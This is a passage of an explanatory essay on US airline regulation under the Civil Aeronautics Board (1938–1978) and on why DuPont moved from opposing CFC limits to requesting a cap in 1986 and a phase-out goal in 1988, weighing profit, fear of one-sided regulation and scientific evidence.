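*Trunk carrier*, a history of the large airlines that flew the main routes, counts 19 passenger airlines that received certificates automatically under the 1938 Act. Mergers had reduced the trunk airlines to about ten by 1978. The Board did not allow any new airline to compete with them on equal terms until shortly before deregulation.

*The Regulated Era 1938-1978*, an enthusiasts' history from Yesterday's Airlines, reports that more than 75 smaller airlines applied for trunk routes after 1950 and that none succeeded. Its figure is close to that of a Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy, which counted 79 applications to enter the scheduled airline business between 1950 and 1974, none of which were approved.

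The Board let some newcomers into marginal markets, such as local airlines serving small towns, but the established airlines fought them even there. In early 1946 fourteen companies applied to carry air freight. The passenger airlines or the Air Transport Association opposed all of them, and the companies still in business had to wait until May 1947 for the Board's permission. The freight companies insisted that they could operate without direct subsidy, which made people wonder why the passenger airlines needed one. *Position of the Freight Carriers Before the Civil Aeronautics Board* suggests that this was one reason for the hostility.

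### What passengers paid

The Board controlled only flights between states, so an airline that stayed inside California or Texas could escape it. Pacific Southwest Airlines did this in California and Southwest Airlines in Texas. Kennedy's subcommittee compared their fares in the mid-1970s with the Board's fares for trips of about the same length:

| Route | Miles | Regulated by the Board? | One-way fare |
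| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles–San Francisco | 338 | No | $18.75 |
| Chicago–Minneapolis | 339 | Yes | $38.89 |
| Dallas–Houston | 239 | No | $23.15, or $13.89 on nights and weekends |
| Las Vegas–Los Angeles | 236 | Yes | $28.70 |

The Chicago passenger paid about twice as much per mile as the Californian. The gap in Texas was about a fifth in the daytime and a half at night. In *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?*, Levine made a more direct comparison between the $22.50 fare from Los Angeles to San Francisco and the higher fare the Board had set for the same flight.

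The comparison somewhat favors the state airlines, which flew busy routes in mostly good weather and had few small towns to serve at a loss. They were also partly regulated. California had some control over fares and, from 1965, over new airlines. Texas licensed Southwest in 1968, but its established rivals kept it in court, and it could not sell tickets until 1971. Even so, busy routes and good weather seem unlikely to explain a fare twice as high.

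High fares did not make the airlines especially rich, because the Act left them free to add flights. Suppose a flight on a 100-seat plane costs $3,000 and the Board has fixed the fare at $50. The airline breaks even with 60 passengers. With 80, it makes $1,000, so it and its rivals add flights to win one another's customers until the average plane carries 60 people and no one makes a profit. At a fare of $37.50, each plane would need 80 passengers to break even. Travelers therefore paid for empty seats and got more departures in return. Landry, the Air Transport Association's general counsel, counted this wide choice of schedules among the successes of regulation. Some business travelers no doubt agreed, but passengers who preferred a cheaper seat on a fuller plane could not buy one.

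### Whether flying became safer

Under the Act, US airlines completed a full year without a fatal accident on March 26, 1940, which Roosevelt marked in a letter printed in the Civil Aeronautics Authority's *Civil Aeronautics Journal* (1940). The run ended that August, when an airliner crashed near Lovettsville, Virginia, killing all 25 people on board. One good year is too little to show that the Act made flying safer, and airlines had also been replacing their older planes with the much better Douglas DC-3.

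Protection from competition could not have prevented many later accidents. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. The problem was crowded skies and inadequate air traffic control. In response, Congress created a new safety agency in 1958 but left economic regulation largely unchanged.

Airlines that flew only within California or Texas are a better test of Gorrell's argument, because they followed federal safety rules but the Board did not protect them from competition. If low fares led to careless flying, these airlines should have had bad safety records. Pacific Southwest had no fatal crash from its founding in 1949 until September 1978, when one of its jets collided with a small plane over San Diego. Southwest had none in the 1970s. Two airlines are a small sample, and fatal crashes are rare enough that a careless airline might go years without one, but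 these records don't support Gorrell's argument.

### The airlines divide

By the 1970s, some of the airlines that regulation protected no longer supported it. Kennedy, Casey and colleagues (1977) debated a bill to reduce the Board's powers. Kennedy claimed support from the airline industry and both parties. Albert Casey ran American Airlines, which opposed deregulation, as did Delta, Eastern and TWA. United, the largest airline, supported deregulation. The Board had tended to give new routes to United's smaller rivals, so United had less to lose from open competition and more to gain. Pan Am, which had long wanted domestic routes and could not get them, also supported the change.

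Yesterday's Airlines says that most of the trunk airlines did not welcome deregulation, and that Braniff refused to believe it would last. Braniff took on as many new routes as it could before the government could change its mind, and the expansion helped to ruin the airline.

An airline's position on deregulation in 1978 depended largely on what the Board had done for it, and the industry's two earlier requests to Congress likewise depended on what airlines had to protect. Both requests came after crashes had frightened the public, and both times aviation leaders asked for federal help in the name of safety. In 1926 hardly any passenger airlines had routes to defend, and the law let in anyone who met its standards. By 1938 the airlines had routes, planes and angry investors, and they asked for a law that could keep out even a safe competitor.

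The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended the airlines' protection from competition but kept federal safety rules in force. The Board's control over routes ended at the end of 1981 and its control over domestic fares a year later, and the Board closed at the end of 1984. A new airline no longer had to prove that the public needed it, but it still had to be fit, willing and able. Wallin writes that competitive pressure affected safety after 1978, but he gives no figures, and the fatal accident rate of the large airlines continued to fall.

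## What DuPont opposed, requested and announced on CFCs, 1974 to 1988

The airlines of 1938 wanted a law to protect a business they intended to keep, whereas DuPont asked for limits on a product it later said it would stop making. DuPont had opposed restrictions on CFCs for twelve years when, in September 1986, it asked for a limit on the world's emissions while denying any immediate danger. In March 1988 it adopted the goal of ending production, saying that new evidence of damage had convinced it. Many accounts merge these two decisions.

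General Motors' laboratories discovered CFCs in the 1920s, and DuPont sold them as Freon. CFCs were cheap and nontoxic, so manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, blow foam, clean electronics and propel aerosol sprays. By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of the company's CFC strategy.

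### A theory and a pledge

CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released, about a billion pounds, were still in the air. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what would happen to them. The gases slowly rise into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. The chlorine then attacks ozone in two steps:

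Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first step, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide. In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom and loses its own, which frees the chlorine to react again. A single chlorine atom can therefore destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the Earth's surface, where it can cause skin cancer and damage crops and marine life.

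Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. DuPont and other chemical companies put $3 million to $5 million into academic research on the theory that CFCs destroy ozone, and DuPont tried to persuade Congress and the regulators that they could safely wait two or three years for the results. DuPont also promised to stop making CFCs "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". Maxwell and Briscoe take this wording from a 1975 report. In newspaper advertisements, the company's chairman wrote of "reputable evidence" rather than "credible research". Accounts date the pledge to either 1974 or 1975, probably because DuPont made it more than once.

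The pledge did not depend on what other producers did, so on its face DuPont was offering to stop alone. But it let DuPont decide which research was credible and which threats were significant, and it gave no schedule for stopping. It was also unclear whether DuPont would act on a prediction of future harm or only on a measured loss of ozone. This mattered over the next thirteen years because, for most of that time, the case against CFCs rested on predictions.

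### Opposing restrictions

While the research went on, DuPont ran a well-financed publicity campaign against regulation. A company spokesman estimated that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed more than 200,000 people.

The campaign failed to save the aerosol business. Legislators in a dozen states introduced bills to regulate CFCs, Oregon banned them in aerosols, and New York required warning labels. Customers moved even faster than legislators. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFC propellants. Other large companies followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The federal government banned nearly all CFC aerosols in 1978.

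The ban applied only in the United States. European governments rejected the American approach, so ICI in Britain and Atochem in France kept selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe give an estimate that US manufacturers lost 20 percent of the global market because of the ban. American producers were much like a firm in the two-firm game that faces a fine when its rival does not.

In 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16 percent, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to restrict other uses of CFCs and eventually to ban them. DuPont helped organize the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of companies that made or bought CFCs, to resist the proposal. The Alliance had little to do, because the public had lost interest once CFCs were gone from spray cans and the Reagan administration was unsympathetic to new rules.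 By 1984 the Academy had cut its estimate to between 2 and 4 percent. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes and argued that any further controls should be international.

In March 1985 governments agreed on the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which provided for research and the exchange of information but did not limit CFCs. Two months later British scientists published evidence that ozone over Antarctica had been falling sharply each spring, by about 40 percent in October 1984. This ozone hole was unexpected, since models had predicted a slow, worldwide decline. Scientists disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or a natural process was causing it.

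### The request of September 1986

By the mid-1980s, growing demand for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the aerosol sales lost in the United States. In June 1986 two scientists in DuPont's Freon division, Joseph Steed and Mack McFarland, began to calculate what this growth would do to the ozone layer. They found significant ozone losses under almost every scenario they tried. The company concluded in an internal assessment that production should not rise above its existing level, and senior management agreed.

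DuPont waited for the Alliance to announce a change of position before it announced its own. In a statement sent with a letter dated September 26, 1986, DuPont concluded that "it now would be prudent to limit world-wide emissions of CFCs" while research continued. It asked for a protocol, or supplementary treaty, under the Vienna Convention. It argued that only international cooperation would work, because the problem was global and controls raised questions of trade and economic fairness. At home, it asked the EPA to negotiate with a committee of CFC makers, users, environmental groups and federal agencies, and to keep any further US regulation consistent with international agreements.

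In the same statement DuPont maintained that emissions at the time posed "no immediate hazard to health or the environment" and that measurements showed no persistent change in the world's total ozone over the previous 20 years. A company could believe this and still ask for a limit if the danger lay in the growth of emissions. The models predicted significant ozone loss if emissions rose to three to five times their level at the time, and at 3 percent growth a year they would triple in about 37 years.

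Even if emissions held steady, the amount of CFCs in the air would keep rising. EPA officials said at the time that only an immediate 85 percent cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating. If they were right, natural processes were removing only about 15 tons for every 100 tons released, so a cap at the 1986 level would have slowed the buildup without ending it. The journal *Environmental Conservation*, which printed DuPont's statement, added a footnote to the claim about measurements that referred readers to a comment by Rowland in the previous issue.

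DuPont said that substitutes could be on sale in volume in roughly five years if the "necessary incentives" existed, which neither the market nor regulation had provided. That time would be needed to test toxicity, build factories and change the equipment that used CFCs. DuPont did not say how high the limit should be or when it should take effect, and it did not mention its pledge to stop production.

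### The Montreal Protocol

DuPont's estimate helped those who wanted more than a cap. The EPA and environmental groups pressed for a complete phase-out within ten years, while DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. European producers suspected that DuPont had already made a breakthrough in substitutes. They reluctantly accepted limits on world production, but only at levels that allowed some growth.

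Twenty-four nations signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and 31 had signed by the following March. It called for a freeze on CFC production, then a 20 percent reduction by 1994 and a further 30 percent by 1999, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone*. The total cut of 50 percent was more than DuPont had asked for, because the company still held that the science justified a limit but not an immediate reduction. Maxwell and Briscoe write that DuPont supported the treaty as an alternative to a stricter American law. Its support also depended on assurances from US officials that the terms would not give European producers a competitive advantage.

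### The refusal and the Ozone Trends Panel

Soon after the signing, research aircraft found chlorine monoxide in the ozone hole. The reactions Molina and Rowland had proposed would produce this compound, so its presence was strong evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone over Antarctica.

On February 22, 1988, Senators Robert Stafford, Max Baucus and Dave Durenberger wrote to DuPont, challenging it to honor its pledge from the 1970s. Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman, refused. He repeated the pledge but wrote that the evidence at the time "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". His letter was dated March 4, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*, published on the day DuPont reversed its position. A chronology, *Additional Dates of Interest*, also puts the refusal in March, three weeks before the reversal. Some accounts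 put it in February, apparently because the senators wrote then.

DuPont could argue that it was keeping to the terms of its pledge, since it had never said what evidence would be enough. But this was harder to argue than in 1986, because there was now a measured loss of ozone over Antarctica and good evidence that chlorine had caused it. Scientists had not yet established a loss over the places where most people live.

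They did so on March 15, eleven days after Heckert's refusal. NASA and four other agencies had set up the Ozone Trends Panel in October 1986 to check reports that ozone was falling around the world. More than 100 scientists took part, including Rowland and DuPont's McFarland, the only member from industry. They reanalyzed nearly all the existing ground and satellite measurements instead of relying on published results. They also allowed for natural variations, such as the solar cycle.

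| Ozone loss in the Northern Hemisphere, 1969–1986 | Measured, 30° to 64° north | Predicted by models, 30° to 60° north |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over the year | 1.7 to 3.0 percent | not given |
| Winter | 2.3 to 6.2 percent | 0.8 to 2.0 percent |
| Summer | not given | 0.5 to 1.0 percent |

Most of the United States and Europe lies in these latitudes. Experts estimated that each 1 percent of ozone lost could increase skin cancer by 5 to 7 percent, so a lasting 2 percent loss might mean 10 to 14 percent more cases. The winter losses were also larger than the models had predicted, so the models were a poor reason for reassurance.

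The panel wrote that the northern losses might be due "wholly, or in part" to gases such as CFCs. It considered man-made chlorine primarily responsible for the losses in Antarctica, where total ozone in spring had fallen by more than 50 percent. It rejected earlier claims, based on satellite data, that the world was losing about 1 percent of its ozone a year, because they had not properly allowed for wear on the instruments. Some newspapers reported the panel's results as a single global figure, although the panel had found the ground data inadequate for the tropics and most of the Southern Hemisphere.

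### The announcement of March 24, 1988

As soon as the panel's findings were public, McFarland and Steed recommended that DuPont curtail CFC production, and senior management agreed in less than a week. On March 24, twenty days after refusing the senators, Heckert wrote to them again to say that DuPont now had the goal of "an orderly transition to the total phase-out" of the most damaging CFCs. He called the panel's findings important new information and said DuPont would encourage other producers to adopt the same goal.

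DuPont also said that the Montreal Protocol was too weak. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reports that, by the company's own analysis, the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century under the treaty, even if the cuts took full effect in five years instead of ten. Eighteen months earlier, DuPont had asked only for a limit on emissions.

No law required DuPont to make any of these cuts. The Senate had approved the protocol 83 to 0 on March 14, the day before the panel reported, making the United States the second nation to act, after Mexico, according to the Climate Institute's *U.S. Follows Mexico, Ratifies Ozone Treaty* (1988). But when President Reagan signed the ratification on April 5, he noted that the treaty could take effect in January 1989 only if at least 11 nations with two-thirds of world consumption ratified it (Reagan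 Library, 1988). Even then, it would bind only governments, which would have to pass rules for their own companies. The EPA had proposed such rules, in line with the treaty, in December 1987 (Los Angeles Times, *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*).

| Measure | Who would have to obey | Status on March 24, 1988 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US ban on most CFC aerosols | Companies in the United States | In force since 1978 |
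| Montreal Protocol: 50 percent cut in CFCs | Governments that ratified it | Not yet in force |
| EPA rule: the same cut for the United States | US producers | Proposed |
| DuPont's phase-out goal | DuPont, by its own choice | Announced, with no legal force |

DuPont hoped to have substitutes for refrigeration within five years, but it had not promised to stop making CFCs by any date. It did not offer to stop while its rivals continued, or to cut its output in the meantime. Its goal of ending production covered only "fully halogenated" CFCs, which contain no hydrogen and so survive long enough to reach the stratosphere in large amounts. It could go on making CFC-22, which does less damage, and develop related substitutes. Later in 1988 Joseph Glas, the director of the Freon division, gave a target date of the turn of the century. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas still treated the protocol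 as the best way to control the world's emissions and urged all nations to ratify it faster.

### Environmentalists, rivals and customers

Environmental groups, which had wanted deeper cuts at Montreal, welcomed the announcement. "A late conversion is better than no conversion at all," said David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council. EPA head Lee Thomas took it as a sign that substitutes could soon be available. Baucus called it a responsible move and told DuPont to press the rest of its industry to follow. DuPont officials said the senators' letter had not affected their decision. When they visited senators to explain the new policy, they did not visit Stafford, who had initiated the letter.

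DuPont's rivals were less impressed. Mike Harris of ICI said it had been clear for some time that fully halogenated CFCs would eventually disappear. Allied-Signal, the second-largest US producer, was already testing its own substitutes for the two CFCs most used in cooling. DuPont and Allied-Signal both expected safety tests to take at least five years.

Customers were worried about supply. Many had been DuPont's allies in the Alliance, and they owned or had sold billions of dollars' worth of equipment that needed CFCs to keep running. US manufacturers had put CFCs in all 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers they made the year before, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Congress had just required more efficient appliances, and manufacturers had planned to comply by using better CFC insulation. A spokeswoman for the appliance makers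 said they could manage a phase-out if they were sure of getting a substitute in commercial quantities. Car makers could accept an orderly phase-out but warned that a quick one would cause trouble for owners of older cars.

DuPont could not give them that assurance. The main substitute it hoped to use for cooling, 134a, contains no chlorine but had not yet passed its toxicity tests. Another promising substitute, a solvent for cleaning electronics, had recently proved highly toxic to laboratory animals partway through a two-year test. DuPont warned that if the substitutes were late, people might have to redesign airtight buildings to let in the breeze.

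Makers of foam food containers could move faster because they already had safer substitutes. In April, fifteen companies that used the most destructive CFCs in egg cartons and fast-food packaging agreed to sign pledges to switch by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*.

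## Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont said it followed the science. Others have said it expected to earn more from substitutes than from CFCs, or feared a strict US law that would not apply to its European rivals. All three explanations could be partly right, and different ones may best explain its 1986 request for a limit and its 1988 phase-out goal.

### The case for profit

Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, make the fullest case that the company acted for profit. Their argument requires that CFCs earned little, that substitutes would sell for much more, that customers would buy substitutes only if regulation removed the cheaper CFCs, and that DuPont could expect a large share of substitute sales.

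CFCs earned DuPont little. After Americans stopped using them in spray cans, US factories could make far more than they could sell. DuPont had to give its large customers heavy discounts, and prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. In the early 1980s, DuPont's CFC business had sales of roughly $600 million a year, only about 2 percent of the company's total, and kept about 3 percent of that $600 million as profit after tax.

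Maxwell and Briscoe report that the substitutes were expected to sell for five to ten times the price of the two most common CFCs. Around 1981, manufacturers had expected substitutes to cost only two to five times as much as CFCs, and Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, writes that they gave up research on substitutes for that reason. Customers could probably have accepted either price, since the refrigerant is a small part of the price of a refrigerator. But substitutes were more expensive to make, so the higher price did not guarantee more profit. Maxwell and Briscoe expected better margins because only a few large chemical companies had the skill to make them, though they give no figure.

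The best-supported part of the argument is that CFC substitutes needed regulation to compete. Customers had no reason to pay five times as much for a gas that did the same job. Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman, later wrote that substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

DuPont could reasonably hope to lead the new market, but its success was far from certain. It was the only large producer with a strong position in the United States, Europe and Japan, though its competitors were also developing substitutes. By September 1988 it hoped to beat them to the new markets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Taking Steps to Protect Endangered Ozone*, which was published after both decisions.

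If profit was DuPont's motive, it is hard to see why the company waited so long to support regulation. A business-school case from INSEAD (2026) asks why DuPont did not turn to science, innovation and cooperation with government in the early 1970s. In 1980 CFCs already earned very little, chemists knew of possible substitutes, and only regulation could make customers switch to them. Yet DuPont opposed the EPA's proposal for such regulation. One explanation is that the proposal covered only the United States and would have left European companies free to sell CFCs everywhere else. But that explanation depends on DuPont's fear of one-sided regulation as well as on the profits from substitutes.

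In 1986 DuPont asked only for a limit on CFCs and wanted a slow transition. This is surprising if DuPont wanted to force its customers onto a new product, because it would then have wanted the old one to disappear. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that a limit was enough to move customers, because those in growing markets would not stay with a product that might run short. A slow transition would also have suited DuPont because it had no substitutes ready to sell.

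A limit could have made DuPont money more simply, by making CFCs scarce and raising their price. On sales of $600 million, a 3 percent price rise would have brought in another $18 million before tax, about as much as the whole business was earning. But DuPont held its prices down after the treaty, apparently to keep its customers for the substitutes. This suggests that by then it cared more about the future market than about a quick gain from CFCs.

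### Whether the substitutes existed

Edward Parson, a law professor who wrote a history of ozone protection, says the substitutes were not ready when governments agreed to cut CFCs. In a reply that appears in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), he distinguishes knowing which chemicals might work from being able to sell them.

Possible substitutes for CFCs were easy to identify. For example, replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12, a common refrigerant, with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which was already on sale. Replacing both gives HFC-32, which has no chlorine to attack ozone. According to Parson, any competent chemist in 1974 could have listed a couple of dozen such compounds. The hard part was finding a cheap way to make them, testing whether they were poisonous, and adapting the machines that would use them.

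DuPont reported in 1979 that substitutes were possible in principle but would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and need ten years of research. When the threat of regulation faded, DuPont and the other producers stopped working on substitutes. In mid-1986 the EPA asked DuPont what it knew, and DuPont repeated its 1979 findings, having learned nothing new since. This time environmental advocates and EPA officials presented the findings as good news, because they meant that several years of work could probably produce usable substitutes at a higher price. Parson dates the important advances in substitutes from early 1988 onward, and they came in many small steps, for particular chemicals in particular uses.

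Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, thinks this greatly understates the substitutes DuPont had. In *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, he points out that DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement for Freon in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. It applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives immediately before and after the Montreal Protocol. In 1988 the head of its Freon division saw "an opportunity for a billion-pound market". The Los Angeles Times reported that, by the time of its March 1988 announcement, DuPont had also introduced substitutes for some uses, including foam food packaging and electronics cleaning. A lawyer who had lobbied for car-repair businesses later recalled, anonymously, that his industry knew before the Senate vote that it would have to switch to more expensive and slightly worse refrigerants.

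Parson and Pielke disagree less than they appear to. A process patent covers one way of making a chemical, but it doesn't show that a factory can make it cheaply or that it is safe to breathe. HFC-134a still had not passed its toxicity tests in 1988. Pielke also doesn't say how many of the 20 applications came before the treaty, or how many of those came after DuPont had asked for a treaty. In Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, Pielke wrote that the business opportunity existed solely because of substitutes. In the later version, which Parson could accept, he wrote that it existed solely because of "the need for" them.

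Pielke's evidence shows that DuPont had good reason to think it could eventually make substitutes, which is all the profit explanation requires. Parson's evidence refutes the stronger claim that DuPont had a secret breakthrough and used the treaty to profit from it.

That story has a weak source. Parson traces it to a 1993 paper in *International Environmental Affairs* that repeated what executives at ICI, DuPont's British rival, had said in interviews. His description fits an article by Maxwell and Sanford Weiner on Britain's response to ozone depletion, which Maxwell and Briscoe cite. Maxwell and Briscoe are more careful in their own paper, crediting DuPont with only limited progress on substitutes and treating the breakthrough as something European producers feared.

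DuPont's research budget is also evidence against the idea that it had made a secret breakthrough. A company with a breakthrough would presumably have spent heavily to bring it to market before its rivals did. DuPont spent $3 million to $4 million a year on substitutes in the later 1970s and nothing in the early 1980s. It started again around the time of the ozone hole, but until the treaty it spent less than half as much, relative to sales, as DuPont businesses normally spent on research. Spending reached the company's normal level only in 1988. Parson describes the work before 1988 as intense, which may be true compared with the early 1980s.

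The budget is still consistent with a profit motive. If substitutes were worthless without regulation, a company interested only in profit would also have waited until governments promised to create the market. The budget doesn't fit the scientific explanation particularly well, because a company seriously worried about ozone in the early 1980s would have kept looking for alternatives.

Dugoua looked for signs of a hidden breakthrough in the whole industry's patents. She counted US patents that mentioned any of 14 possible CFC substitutes and compared them with patents mentioning similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Before 1987 the average substitute appeared in 5.4 new patents a year, with no upward trend. From 1988 to 1992 it appeared in about 21 more a year than expected from the comparison chemicals, a rise of nearly 400 percent. A second method of comparison put the rise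 at 135 percent.

Dugoua argues that if companies had been hiding finished inventions, they would have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty made them valuable, because several rivals were working on the same chemicals. She found instead that the number of patents rose gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. Her figures are for all companies together, so DuPont could still have been an exception. The scientific findings of March 1988 also fall in the same period, so she cannot separate their effect from the treaty's.

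### The story about expiring patents

According to a popular version of the profit explanation, DuPont's patent on Freon was about to run out, so the company wanted Freon banned and replaced with a new product it had patented. Some people who worked in the refrigeration trade at the time believed this.

Patent expiry does not explain DuPont's change of position, because the patents on the original CFCs expired in the 1940s. Chemists had discovered the compounds in the 1920s, and US patents then lasted 17 years. By the 1970s DuPont had been competing with other producers for years. The price of a patented product does not usually fall so far that it earns only 3 percent. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patent expiry did not influence the decision. They would have had reason to say so in any case, but the dates support them.

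New patents on substitutes could still have mattered, since they could protect DuPont from the competition that had made CFCs so unprofitable. The 1980 patent would not have protected it for long. If the government granted the patent that year, it would have expired in 1997. DuPont estimated in 1986 that substitutes were about five years from being sold in volume, which would have left roughly six years of patent protection once sales began.

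### What the substitutes had to earn

DuPont's old business earned $18 million a year, a 3 percent margin on $600 million in sales. If the substitutes needed $500 million of capital, about what DuPont said it had invested by 1993, and that capital had to earn 10 percent a year, the required return would be $50 million. By this rough calculation, DuPont would have had to earn $68 million a year from substitutes to be no worse off than before.

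If substitutes earn 10 percent of sales before the cost of that capital, DuPont needs sales of $680 million. Its old volume of CFCs would sell for $3 billion at five times the old price, so DuPont needs to sell only about 23 percent of that volume.

The sales and the 3 percent margin are real figures from the 1980s, and the fivefold price is the low end of the range that Maxwell and Briscoe give. The 10 percent return on capital and the 10 percent margin are assumptions. DuPont also could not have known in 1986 what the new factories would cost. Changing only the margin makes a large difference:

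| Margin on substitutes (assumed) | Sales needed | Share of old volume needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 percent | $1,360 million | 45 percent |
| 10 percent | $680 million | 23 percent |
| 15 percent | $453 million | 15 percent |

The Freon division's "billion-pound market" gives a rough idea of what DuPont expected in 1988. The world produced 2.28 billion pounds of the ozone-depleting compounds in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times, so a billion pounds would be about 44 percent of that. If DuPont's own sales shrank proportionally, it would sell almost twice as much as it needed at a 10 percent margin, and roughly as much as it needed at 5 percent. Substitutes were therefore a promising business, but a price war among the producers could have left DuPont no better off.

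The calculation also shows that DuPont had little to lose by giving up CFCs. If it expected regulation to end its CFC sales anyway, it could leave out the lost $18 million, but the volume it needed would fall only from 23 to 17 percent, because the return on the new factories accounts for most of the $68 million. DuPont could count on that return only if its customers could not keep buying CFCs elsewhere, so it needed a rule that also applied to its competitors.

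### The threat of a law that stopped at the border

DuPont had good reason in 1986 to expect new restrictions in the United States. Pielke notes that the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act had made action on ozone the default even when the science was uncertain. In the spring of 1986 environmental groups demanded immediate cuts in CFCs. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council warned of an emergency that would make Chernobyl "look like a trash fire at the county dump". Lee Thomas of the EPA said that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere.

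Maxwell and Briscoe report that Steed, of DuPont's Freon division, and Kevin Fay, director of the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, both thought strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. The 1978 aerosol ban had given them a good idea of what such regulation would do.

Public pressure was weaker than this suggests. In a poll taken around the end of 1987, which Pielke cites, Americans ranked ozone depletion fourteenth out of 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half expressed serious concern. But if regulators already had the authority to act, DuPont had reason to fear regulation even without a public uproar. Congress was also a threat. Senator John Chafee had his own CFC bills in 1987. According to a note in Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), he asked the chief US negotiator whether they had helped in the talks for a strong treaty, and the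 negotiator said they had.

The behavior of other companies helps to distinguish fear of regulation from hope of profit as a motive. The Alliance, which announced its support for international limits shortly before DuPont did, included companies that bought CFCs. These companies had no substitutes to sell and could expect to pay more for Freon's replacements, so profit from substitutes cannot explain why they changed their position. Fear of an American law can. Their decision was not entirely independent, however, because DuPont had worked to persuade them.

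European producers are a better comparison. ICI could read the same scientific reports as DuPont and could also hope to profit from substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe judged that the two companies had the same long-term economic interests. But DuPont welcomed a limit earlier than ICI did, and the European producers accepted only limits that left room for growth, so those interests do not appear to have been decisive. The best explanation for the difference is that ICI, unlike DuPont, did not face a strict law at home.

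ICI also had more CFC sales to lose than DuPont, because Europeans still used CFCs in spray cans. Both companies helped shape the government policies they were responding to. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, describes DuPont and ICI as important influences on the positions that governments took into the treaty talks. ICI may have faced less threat of regulation partly because its government listened to it.

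### The scientific explanation

DuPont employed people to follow the science, including Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist hired in the early 1980s. Haas, who drew on more than 35 interviews from 1988 to 1990, argues that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials influenced both DuPont and the US government. Once both had changed course, other companies and governments faced a different situation. Parson agrees that science mattered in 1986. He says the industry supported a limit in response to evidence of risk, and that the availability of alternatives had nothing to do with it.

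The important change in DuPont's 1986 assessment was in how much CFC the industry was making. Small differences in growth have large effects over a century. In one set of projections that Haas cites, emissions growing by 2.5 percent a year did 90 percent more damage to public health than emissions growing by 1.2 percent. The assessment contained little new atmospheric science. Steed and McFarland used models and assumptions similar to those in a 1985 report by the World Meteorological Organization.

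DuPont told the public that it might take decades to settle the main scientific questions, and treated this as a reason to limit emissions without waiting. That reasoning would have been just as sensible in 1980, when the National Academy of Sciences was predicting a large loss of ozone, but DuPont then treated uncertainty as a reason to wait. Renewed growth in production and the ozone hole partly explain the change. But the political danger had also grown, and a company that expects regulation anyway has less reason to insist on certainty.

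The scientific explanation is much stronger for 1988, when DuPont reversed its position nine days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported. Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont manager, told Congress that "not one time that week" had anyone discussed the decision's financial effect on the business. Heckert said that once hard evidence appeared, the company "didn't hesitate to act". Both executives were defending their own company, and Heckert's account is generous to DuPont, since he had refused a phase-out earlier the same month.

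McFarland was on the panel, so he presumably knew its findings before the public did. But a panel member would normally keep unpublished results to himself, so McFarland's early knowledge doesn't show that Heckert refused in bad faith.

The managers also discussed matters other than ozone that week. DuPont's vice president for external affairs, whom Maxwell and Briscoe call Malloy, argued that if DuPont did nothing, another producer would announce its withdrawal first. He wanted DuPont to get most of the public credit. Bedsole's statement could still be literally true, because public credit is not CFC revenue. Public credit still mattered to DuPont, which had a reputation to protect in the other 98 percent of its business. Maxwell and Briscoe add that DuPont officials knew the panel's findings would soon bring faster regulation.

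### Which explanation fits which decision

DuPont's fear that the United States would regulate alone best explains why it asked for a limit in 1986. This fear accounts for its insistence on a treaty, the support of customers who would have to pay more, and the resistance of European producers. It also explains why DuPont asked for only a modest limit, since a modest treaty might prevent a stricter law at home. The new production figures probably persuaded DuPont's scientists that a limit was justified as well as likely. The prospect of selling substitutes made a limit easier to accept, but DuPont had turned down much the same prospect in 1980. Most of the evidence about what DuPont's managers feared comes from their own accounts years later, so this conclusion is only moderately secure.

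The panel's findings best explain DuPont's reversal in 1988. In the twenty days between Heckert's two letters, CFCs did not become less profitable and no substitute passed its tests. The Senate approved the treaty during that time, but DuPont already supported the treaty, which did not require a phase-out. The findings also made stricter regulation more likely, so DuPont may have been responding partly to the law it expected.

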